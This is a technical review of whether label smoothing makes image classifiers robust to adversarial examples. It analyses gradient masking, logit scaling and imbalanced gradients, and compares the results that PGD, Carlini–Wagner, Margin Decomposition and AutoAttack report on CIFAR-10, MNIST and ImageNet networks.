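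Neither argument rules out that smoothing moves the boundary in a deep network trained on real images, where the data are not Gaussian and the features change during training. But the smoothed loss alone gives no general reason for the boundary to move away from the images.

### Gradient norms in trained networks

The MNIST measurements by Shafahi and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how smoothing affects logit gradients, but they appear only as histograms for small networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) measures related quantities in networks trained against attacks that change a limited number of pixels. Soft labels made the loss change less quickly, but had only a marginal effect on the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. These findings concern adversarial training, so they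 don't show what smoothing does to the input gradients of a network trained on ordinary images.

A gradient's direction has to be measured separately from its size. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that adversarial training with a small ε made networks smoother but their gradients less similar to those of other networks. That similarity matters for transferred attacks, and the gradient norm doesn't measure it.

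In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient for several publicly available ImageNet networks. They also compared images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed with images on which it succeeded. The table includes accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The perturbation limit was ε = 4/255.

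| Network | Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Mean gradient norm | Where PGD failed | Where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |

On average, the robust networks had gradients 50 to 100 times smaller. But the smallest gradients in the table, with a mean norm of 0.030, came from the ordinary ResNet-50 on the 0.25% of images where PGD failed. Those images were not robust, since AutoAttack then reduced the network's accuracy to zero. PGD probably failed on them because the softmax had saturated.

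The ordinary Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, had no such vanishing gradients, and its mean gradient norm was still 546 where PGD failed. Training recipes for these transformers usually include label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Both methods keep the residual from vanishing, so they may account for the difference. But the two networks also have very different architectures, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

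### Penalising the input gradient directly

Label smoothing reaches the input gradient only indirectly, by changing the logits that training aims for. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead added the size of the gradient to the training loss:

L = 0.8 L_CE + 1.2 (ε/s) ‖∇ₓL_CE‖₁

Here ε is 4/255 and s = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the images. The product of ε and the ℓ1 norm is the linear estimate of how much a one-step FGSM attack would raise the loss, so the penalty discourages that increase. The network never trains on adversarial examples.

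They applied the penalty to a Swin transformer on ImageNet and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At ε = 4/255, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. It took 1.85 seconds per batch of images, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. Label smoothing adds practically no computing time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list mixup with label smoothing as a standard part of their Swin training recipes. If their ordinary network followed the same recipe, though, the usual amount of smoothing did not protect it from changes of even a single brightness step.

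A gradient penalty could in principle lead to masking too, because a network could reduce the penalty by becoming so confident that the residual vanished, without moving the boundary. Accuracy above 50% under AutoAttack is good evidence that the network did more than this, because AutoAttack includes attacks that don't depend on the cross-entropy gradient. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues increased ε using 100-step PGD, accuracy also declined smoothly toward zero and stayed within 10 percentage points of the adversarially trained network's.

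Earlier attempts to train with gradient penalties had given weak results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each value inside a network. Older networks mostly use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. To test this explanation, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU. They briefly retrained all versions in the same way, then applied the gradient penalty and adversarial training to copies of each.

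With ReLU, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely increased robustness. With GeLU, the same network reached nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as its adversarially trained copy. In a separate experiment, a network trained to concentrate its input gradients on the edges in each image, with no penalty on their size, also became significantly more robust. Robustness therefore depends on more than the size of the gradient at an image.

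## How do gradient-based attacks respond?

FGSM and PGD change each colour value by a fixed amount, and the gradient determines only whether the value goes up or down. If label smoothing multiplied every entry of the attacker's gradient by the same positive factor, both attacks would produce the same images. Smoothing can therefore weaken them only by changing the gradient's direction or by making its entries so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Some other attacks depend on the size of the gradients or logits. Calculations without a named source are original.

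### Attacks that ignore the size of the gradient

The size of the loss gradient matters little to PGD. In an unsmoothed network with a logit gap of 15, the gradient at a clean image can be thousands of times smaller than in a smoothed network. Yet Fu and colleagues found that PGD reduced their unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy, while the network smoothed with α = 0.9 kept about 75%.

When the attacker's limit is on the ℓ2 norm, PGD usually divides the gradient g by its own length:

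x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · g/‖g‖₂)

Every step then has length η before the projection, however small the gradient is.

Shrinking the logits is not the same as shrinking the gradient, however. The input gradient of the one-hot cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇ₓL = Σ_{j≠y} p_j(∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_y)

For the cat photograph, "dog" has 72% of the total weight. Doubling all the logits raises its share to 98%, and dividing them by 3.33 lowers it to 24%. Larger logits therefore shift the cross-entropy attack's weight toward the highest-scoring wrong class, while smaller logits spread it more evenly over all nine wrong classes. The margin loss, z_max − z_y, uses only the highest-scoring wrong class, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the direction of its gradient.

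### Gradients that round to zero

If the computer rounds a derivative to zero, its sign is also zero and the attack does not change that colour value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which never changes the predicted class. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

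Defensive distillation, an early defence, fails in the same way. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, dividing both networks' logits by a temperature T during training. The second network then runs without this division, so its logits are about T times larger than usual. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the logits had an average ℓ1 norm of 482 at T = 100, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

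If ten logits sum to zero and the nine wrong ones are equal, an ℓ1 norm of 482 means a logit gap of 268. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the whole residual rounds to zero.

Label smoothing also trains on softened targets, but it has no temperature to remove afterwards, and the logits stay small. At the optimum for α = 0.1, the residual norm is 0.095, so the loss gradient could round to zero only if the logit gradients were themselves zero or extremely small. Dividing the logits, which helps when the softmax is saturated, is therefore no remedy for a smoothed network. If the logits of the wrong classes are equal, the division doesn't change the direction of the cross-entropy gradient.

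Saturation also only partly explained how defensive distillation blocked attacks. Dividing the logits by the temperature T made an older cross-entropy attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and the paper could not explain why.

### Attacks that depend on the size of the logits

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from the same paper, looks for the smallest change δ that turns an image into a chosen target class t. In its ℓ2 version, it minimises:

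‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The first term measures the change to the image, and the second measures how far the target class is from being the predicted class. The weight c balances the two. The confidence κ sets how far the target class must lead the others before the second term stops falling.

Both settings depend on the scale of the logits. If all the logits are divided by 3.33, c must be 3.33 times larger to keep the same balance. On the MNIST network in the original paper, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. After such a division, c = 0.3 would act like 0.09. Setting κ = 10 requires a lead that is ordinary in a network with gaps of 15, but more than twice the gap that minimizes the smoothed loss at α = 0.1.

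The original attack avoids most of this problem by searching for a suitable c separately for each image. The search works less well when the second term uses softmax outputs instead of logits. For one such objective, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly 500,000. A value of c large enough to start the attack is then far too large later on. Label smoothing should reduce this difficulty, because in the earlier calculation for a straight line between two photographs, the loss gradient grew only tenfold between the smoothed image and the decision boundary.

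Fu and colleagues used a fixed weight of c = 0.1 for their Carlini–Wagner test, with an ℓ2 limit of 140/255, or 0.55. At α = 0.9, the optimal logit gap is only 0.75, so completely reversing it lowers the attack's weighted logit term by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Their formula adds the distance without squaring it, so an adversarial example that reverses the gap scores worse than the original image if it is more than 0.15 away from that image. With a squared distance, the threshold would be 0.39. For a network with a gap of 15, reversing the gap would lower the weighted logit term by 3, easily enough to offset the full distance of 0.55.

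The poorly scaled weight c may partly explain why the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the attack started at the original image, but only 8.49% when it started at a completely black one. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point. A search over c would have tested whether the weight also contributed.

The size of the gradient also matters when an attack takes steps proportional to it. Fu and colleagues built such an attack by writing each colour value as a tanh function of a new variable, which keeps the image within the permitted limits, and running ordinary gradient descent on the new variables. Against the smoothed network, larger steps made the attack much more effective, and accuracy was still falling as the number of steps increased towards 500. The adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to both settings.

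They interpret this as evidence that larger steps help the attack escape from a poor direction. But an attack that uses raw gradients also moves slowly when the gradient is small, even if its direction is perfect. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, but PGD with sign steps can, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect how far each step moves.

### When one logit dominates the direction

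Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe how the margin loss can lead an attack in a poor direction. Its gradient has two terms:

∇ₓ(z_max − z_y) = ∇ₓz_max + ∇ₓ(−z_y)

The first term raises the highest wrong logit and the second lowers the correct one. If the terms conflict and one is much larger, the larger one determines the attack's direction.

Their example has one input number, two classes and a perturbation limit of ε = 2. At the starting point x = 0, class 1 is correct. Both logits fall as x increases, but z₁ falls faster. Suppose the slopes are −1 for z₁ and −0.2 for z₂. The margin loss z₂ − z₁ then has a slope of +0.8, so PGD moves right and ends at x = 2, where the model still predicts class 1. The model makes an error near x = −2, where z₂ has risen above z₁. An attack that increased z₂ alone would have moved left and found this error.

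Moving right was correct for a very small step, because the margin loss increases in that direction. The attack fails because the logits curve farther from the starting input. In a linear classifier, the same imbalance would not hurt the attack.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance at an image using only the input values for which the two terms have opposite signs. They divide these values into two groups by which term is larger, and add up the absolute values of the margin gradient in each group. The Gradient Imbalance Ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller. The following example has four input values.

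| Input value | ∇z_max | −∇z_y | Sum | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −z_y |
| B | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −z_y |
| C | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | z_max |
| D | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | No conflict |

The sums are 0.7 for A and B and 0.1 for C, so the ratio is 7. Dividing all the logits by the same number would not change the ratio.

Ma and colleagues found much higher ratios in some published defences than in an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. On four defences with high ratios, 20-step PGD worked better when it maximised z_max alone than when it maximised the whole margin loss. Using cross-entropy gave almost the same results as lowering the correct logit, z_y, alone, so z_y evidently dominated that loss too. For one image, the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the correct logit but rose steeply in the opposite direction,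 so an attack could succeed there by first raising the correct logit.

### Why equal wrong logits produce this imbalance

Ma and colleagues are suspicious of label smoothing because it makes the logits of the wrong classes nearly equal, which they expect to shrink the input gradients for those classes. A short derivation shows when this causes a conflict.

Suppose that all the wrong logits are exactly equal in a region around the image and that the logits sum to zero. Each wrong logit is then −z_y/(K − 1), and its gradient is:

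∇ₓz_j = −∇ₓz_y/(K − 1)

The gradient of the margin loss becomes −K/(K − 1) · ∇ₓz_y for any wrong class j the attacker chooses, so it doesn't depend on which class is closest to the image. With ten classes, the correct logit supplies 90% of this gradient and the wrong logit 10%. Both terms point in the same direction, so the Gradient Imbalance Ratio is undefined.

A conflict requires the wrong logits to differ. Add a class-specific part d_j to each wrong gradient:

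∇ₓz_j = −∇ₓz_y/(K − 1) + d_j

Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit has derivative g with respect to a colour value. The terms conflict when d_j has the same sign as g and is more than 0.11 times its size, but the correct logit dominates until d_j reaches 1.11 times g. Modest differences between the wrong classes therefore produce conflicts in which the correct logit almost always dominates.

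The effect is easy to calculate if g and d_j are independent and normally distributed across the colour values. The table's first column is the standard deviation of d_j divided by that of g. The last column is the share of colour values that a sign attack on the margin loss moves in the same direction as an attack on the correct logit alone.

| Relative size of d_j | Gradient Imbalance Ratio | Same direction as −z_y alone |
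|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 97% |

At a relative size of 1, all the logits respond about equally strongly to the image, and neither term dominates. As the wrong logits become more alike, the ratio rises quickly, and the margin attack becomes an attack on the correct logit. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' observations, though real derivatives need not be independent or normally distributed.

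Adding the same function of x to every logit can change the Gradient Imbalance Ratio, because it changes ∇ₓz_max and ∇ₓz_y, even though the probabilities and the margin loss stay the same. This calculation avoids that weakness by assuming the logits sum to zero. In the one-dimensional example, the two terms conflict only because both logits fall together. If two logits always sum to zero, their gradients are exact opposites, so the terms never conflict.

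### Attacking the two terms separately

The Margin Decomposition attack by Ma and colleagues has 100 steps, split into two stages. For the first 20 steps, it maximises either z_max or −z_y alone, switching between them at each restart. For the remaining 80, it maximises the full margin loss. Each restart begins at a random point within the perturbation limit, and the step size in each stage falls gradually from 2ε to zero.

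A direct test of label smoothing used four WideResNet-34-10s, which are large residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10. Two had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, and one of each pair used a smoothing parameter of 0.5. All four were attacked at ε = 8/255.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
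| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 10.86 percentage points for the ordinary network and by 5.83 for the adversarially trained one, but both gains disappeared under the new attack. Smoothing also raised the Gradient Imbalance Ratio, especially with ordinary training. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training limits this effect because its examples push images towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong logits from becoming equal.

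The 10.86% is far below the 75% that Fu and colleagues measured on the same type of network. Fu and colleagues used heavier smoothing and ran PGD for 20 steps with no restarts, while Ma and colleagues used 100 steps and five restarts.

Fu and colleagues, responding to an early version of this work, object that imbalanced gradients are too absolute an explanation for label smoothing and that the paper doesn't explain how smoothing causes the imbalance. The derivation above gives a possible mechanism, but the evidence that this mechanism defeats PGD is still indirect, because Margin Decomposition differs from the PGD baseline in step size as well as loss. Its steps start at 16/255, while PGD's stay at 0.8/255, and Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps made their attack clearly stronger.

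Other tests suggest that the separate terms do contribute. On Adv-Interp, a defence that combines adversarial examples with label smoothing, accuracy was 90.25% on clean images and 73.05% under PGD. Margin Decomposition lowered it to 45.07%, and using the separate terms alone, without the second stage, lowered it to 45.72%. When the length of the first stage was varied from 5 to 50 steps, the attack was usually strongest at about 20 and weaker at both extremes.

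Repeating PGD didn't close the gap. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of 400 steps each left Adv-Interp with 70.70% accuracy. An attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, left it with 73.25%. Ma and colleagues think momentum may even weaken the attack by reinforcing a poor direction.

The usual signs of masked gradients were also absent. PGD beat FGSM, succeeded on every image when the limit was removed, and beat attacks transferred from ordinary networks. For images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random samples within the limit found no errors either. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at nearby points, fooled Adv-Interp on only 24.80% of images with the margin loss, but on 40.30% with the two-stage losses. The margin loss therefore misdirected the attack even when the gradient was estimated without differentiating the network.

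### A loss that removes the dominant term

AutoAttack approaches the problem by combining different attacks. Croce and Hein designed it to run without any tuning by the user, and count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** adjusts its own step size.
- **Auto-PGD with a ratio loss** tries nine target classes in turn.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that leads to a different class, again for nine targets.
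- **Square Attack** randomly changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped increasing, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. These rules depend only on whether the loss rose, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant would not affect them.

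Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

The second attack uses a version of their Difference of Logits Ratio loss. Let π order the logits from highest to lowest, so that z_π1 is the highest and z_π3 the third highest. With z_max again as the best wrong logit, the loss is:

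DLR = −(z_y − z_max)/(z_π1 − z_π3)

For the cat photograph, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Doubling the logits or adding 100 to each doesn't change the loss, because both changes cancel in the ratio. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

The ratio also has a useful effect on direction. For a correctly classified image, let a = z_y − z_π2 and b = z_y − z_π3, the gaps to the two best wrong classes. The loss is −a/b, and its input gradient is:

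∇ₓDLR = −((b − a)/b²)∇ₓz_y + (1/b)∇ₓz_π2 − (a/b²)∇ₓz_π3

When the two best wrong classes tie, a equals b and the first term disappears. What remains is the difference between their gradients, divided by the gap:

∇ₓDLR = (∇ₓz_π2 − ∇ₓz_π3)/b

So the attack starts by separating the two wrong classes instead of lowering the correct logit. In the derivation above, the difference between them equals d_π2 − d_π3, the class-specific information that the correct logit had masked. A near tie has a similar effect. When the correct logit exceeds the two wrong ones by 4.4 and 4.6, its gradient gets 1/23 of the weight given to the gradient of the best wrong class. The correct logit's relative weight gradually recovers as the two wrong logits separate.

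The ratio loss doesn't help an attack when the two largest wrong-class logits are equal throughout a region, not just at one point, because the loss is then −1 everywhere in that region and its gradient is zero.

AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss replaces z_max with the logit of a chosen class and changes the denominator to z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2. When all the wrong logits tie, the gradient of this loss with respect to the correct logit is also zero.

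Ma and colleagues ran several of these attacks on three defences that use label smoothing during adversarial training, and on standard adversarial training.

| Defence | PGD | Margin loss, each target | Ratio loss | Ratio loss, each target | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 66.30% | 52.87% | 37.53% | 36.46% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 43.37% | 51.82% | 37.29% | 36.65% |
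| Bilateral | 61.20% | 57.51% | 46.36% | 38.55% | 36.61% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.67% | 51.22% | 44.52% | 44.45% |

On Adv-Interp, switching from PGD to the untargeted ratio loss lowered accuracy from 73.05% to 52.87%. Aiming the margin loss at each wrong class in turn lowered it only to 66.30%. So choosing a target class isn't always enough, which we would expect if the correct logit still dominates the gradient. Part of the difference may again come from step size, because the ratio-loss attack used Auto-PGD and the margin-loss attack used small constant steps.

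The ratio loss is sometimes less effective than cross-entropy, so AutoAttack uses both. Against standard adversarial training, the untargeted ratio loss left 51.22% accuracy, while PGD with cross-entropy left 45.32%. All three defences with label smoothing looked much stronger than standard adversarial training under PGD, but were about 8 percentage points weaker than it under AutoAttack.

### When the direction keeps changing

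A gradient can also mislead an attack by changing direction from step to step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports this in image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the network samples a class, half the time uniformly and otherwise from its own probabilities, and receives a reward if the class is correct. The study did not involve label smoothing, but it measured the size and stability of gradients during an attack.

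On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of ℓ2 PGD with ε = 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. During the attack, the gradient norm was about 0.1 for the first network and 0.6 for the second. The cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones) was about −0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

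Zou and colleagues conclude that each PGD step was unreliable in direction and limited in size. The claim about size doesn't fit their attack, which divides each gradient by its length, so every step is 0.3 long before projection. A small gradient does limit how much a step raises the loss, but the loss also depends on the scale of the logits.

Changing directions are a more plausible cause. If the steps have lengths ℓ_t, and θ_ij is the angle between steps i and j, the squared distance from the starting point is:

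R² = Σ_t ℓ_t² + 2 Σ_{i<j} ℓ_iℓ_j cos θ_ij

Without the limit, 250 steps in the same direction would cover a distance of 75. If all 250 steps were at right angles to one another, they would cover a net distance of 4.7, and steps that partly reverse one another would cover even less.

The paper's other attacks show that the network trained with reinforcement learning still had adversarial examples. Sign-based ℓ∞ PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 15.76%, compared with 13.35% for the network trained ordinarily. Any change allowed by this limit has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 2 could also use it. Yet ℓ2 PGD with ε = 2 left the reinforcement-learning network with 69.05% accuracy, so this attack missed existing adversarial examples for more than half of all test images.

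Zou and colleagues attribute the better performance of the ℓ∞ attack to the sign operation, which discards the gradient's size. ℓ2 PGD also discards the overall size, but the sign operation removes the differences in size between the derivatives for individual colour values too, so a few large derivatives can't dominate the step. Their experiments don't test whether this is why the ℓ∞ attack worked better.

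The ℓ2 attack was also suspiciously weak against some undefended networks. One of them, an 18-layer residual network, kept 46.08% accuracy at ε = 7. Zou and colleagues attribute this to its architecture.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy nearly eliminated the advantage of training the six-layer network with reinforcement learning, leaving it with 16.71% accuracy, compared with 15.42% after ordinary training. Adversarial examples made using the ordinarily trained network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Adding reinforcement learning to adversarial training gave a larger gain, raising accuracy under Auto-PGD from 24.87% to 36.27%.

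## How robust are label-smoothed models when the attack is strengthened?

Several papers reported that label smoothing alone made networks much harder to fool, but most of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest accuracy measured under any attack at a given ε is the tightest bound available. Calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named.

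### The early claims

Later papers usually credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) with the idea of using label smoothing as a defence. But according to Summers and Dinneen, Kurakin and colleagues found that same year that a small amount of label smoothing made an ImageNet network about 1% less robust.

Summers and Dinneen found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. They trained 18-layer residual networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked them with ε = 0.03. Smoothing with just s = 0.01, which leaves 0.99 on the correct class, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose more gradually as they increased s.

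The table compares a network trained with heavier label smoothing to networks trained ordinarily and adversarially. The SPSA attack, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, was run on 1,000 images.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.4% | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| FGSM | 6.1% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
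| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Against a five-step PGD attack, the smoothed network was almost as accurate as the adversarially trained one, and it was 11 percentage points more accurate on clean images. But increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 27.2 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 0.1. At least 27% of the test images therefore had adversarial examples that 20-step PGD had missed. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing makes adversarial examples harder to find but gives only mild protection in the worst case.

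They could not explain why such a small amount of smoothing helps against FGSM. One possible reason is that smoothing makes the wrong classes almost equally probable at the original image, so the gradient there no longer favours the wrong class that is easiest to reach. FGSM uses only that first gradient, whereas PGD can correct its direction once the logits of the wrong classes begin to separate.

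Better accuracy under FGSM did not imply better accuracy under PGD. When Summers and Dinneen trained with a variant of mixup, accuracy under FGSM rose to 30.8%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 0%.

The results were also much worse on two other datasets: CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
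|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 59.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 55.0% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 50.2% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 96.7% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | Label smoothing | 97.0% | 50.8% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 85.3% | 50.5% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 38.0% |

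A given smoothing strength allows larger logit gaps with 100 classes, which might explain the failure on CIFAR-100 but can't explain the one on SVHN, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10. The SVHN attack had a larger perturbation limit, ε = 12/255, but the adversarially trained network still withstood it on 38% of images.

### Attacks that disagree with one another

Goibert and Dohmatob tested their four versions of label smoothing against several attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps from the original image, without a random start. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest estimated decision boundary and repeats this until the predicted class changes. The table shows their results for standard smoothing on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network.

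| Attack | Ordinary | s = 0.005 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 0.05 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.4% |
| BIM, ε = 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 39.8% | 94.0% |
| BIM, ε = 0.4 | 0.0% | 81.5% | 68.9% | 16.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 3.5% | 18.3% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 44.2% |

The 81.5% accuracy at ε = 0.4 is hard to believe. With that limit, an attacker can turn black pixels into a grey of 0.4 and white pixels into a grey of 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. The adversarially trained network lost almost half its accuracy when ε rose from 0.2 to 0.4, but the lightly smoothed one lost only 0.2 points. BIM found few additional adversarial examples in a much larger region, so it was probably stuck.

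The best amount of smoothing also depends on the attack. Accuracy is highest with the lightest smoothing under BIM at ε = 0.4, and with the heaviest under DeepFool. If smoothing had moved the decision boundary away from the images, we would expect the networks' ranking to be more consistent across the two attacks.

Goibert and Dohmatob note that they could not set the perturbation limit ε for DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. Any accuracy above zero under an unlimited attack therefore measures how often the attack failed, and does not measure how far the images are from the decision boundary.

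On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network trained with label smoothing (s = 0.4) kept 15.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary network. According to a footnote in the paper, the attack ran for too few iterations on this network, and more "would have broken the models". The paper's overall conclusion that label smoothing is competitive with adversarial training is based partly on results like this one.

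### Many restarts against logit squeezing

The first thorough re-evaluation was of logit squeezing, the penalty on squared logits that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, because the original networks were not public. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then ran the attack with the best settings from many random starting points.

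On MNIST, the usual attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 within ε = 0.3. The tuned attack took 200 steps of 0.196, each about two-thirds of ε, and restarted 10,000 times. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 16/255, twice the usual one, and tuning changed the attack from ten steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255 with 100 restarts.

| Data | Training | Usual PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts | SPSA |
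|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network looked more robust than the adversarially trained one under the usual attack but was less robust under the strongest. On Tiny ImageNet, the squeezed network had 12.8% accuracy under the weakest attack and 0.8% under the strongest, while an ordinary network kept 0.4%.

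Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks in the squeezed networks. An attack that climbs the gradient can stop at one of these peaks before it reaches a higher loss elsewhere. The researchers also recorded the final loss of each of the 10,000 restarts for single MNIST images. A loss above 2.30 (−ln 0.1) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.30.

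If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single run fails 99.9% of the time, but the probability that 10,000 runs all fail is only about 0.005%. Whether a network appears robust can therefore depend on the number of restarts.

SPSA was less effective than PGD with many restarts on both datasets. It doesn't use the network's exact gradients, but it still tries to increase the loss step by step and can get stuck at the same local maxima. A network that withstands one run of SPSA could still have many adversarial examples.

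These results show that logit squeezing is not robust, but they are not direct evidence about label smoothing. They still bear on the most impressive MNIST result for label smoothing, the 78.35% that Shafahi and colleagues obtained with noise of the same strength. Their attack also used 40 steps at ε = 0.3. A similar result for logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 5.0% under a stronger attack, so the 78.35% might fall just as far.

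Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) concluded in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* that combining noise with label smoothing does not increase robustness. They attributed the apparent gains to gradient masking, and proposed a measure of robustness based on the curvature of the loss, along with a check for masked gradients that uses black-box attacks. Some defences performed up to 32% worse by this measure than by earlier metrics. The method was evaluated on adversarially trained networks, so the 32% does not estimate how much smoothing alone inflates robust accuracy.

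### Eight attacks on one smoothed network

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test of label smoothing. They first compared smoothing strengths under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The defence became noticeable above α = 0.3 and was strongest at α = 0.9, so they used 0.9 in the remaining tests. They attacked two WideResNet-34-10 networks at ε = 8/255, one trained with this smoothing and the other adversarially trained.

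| Attack | Steps | Step size | Restarts | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2ε | None | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD | 10 | ε/5 | None | 64.01% | 52.32% |
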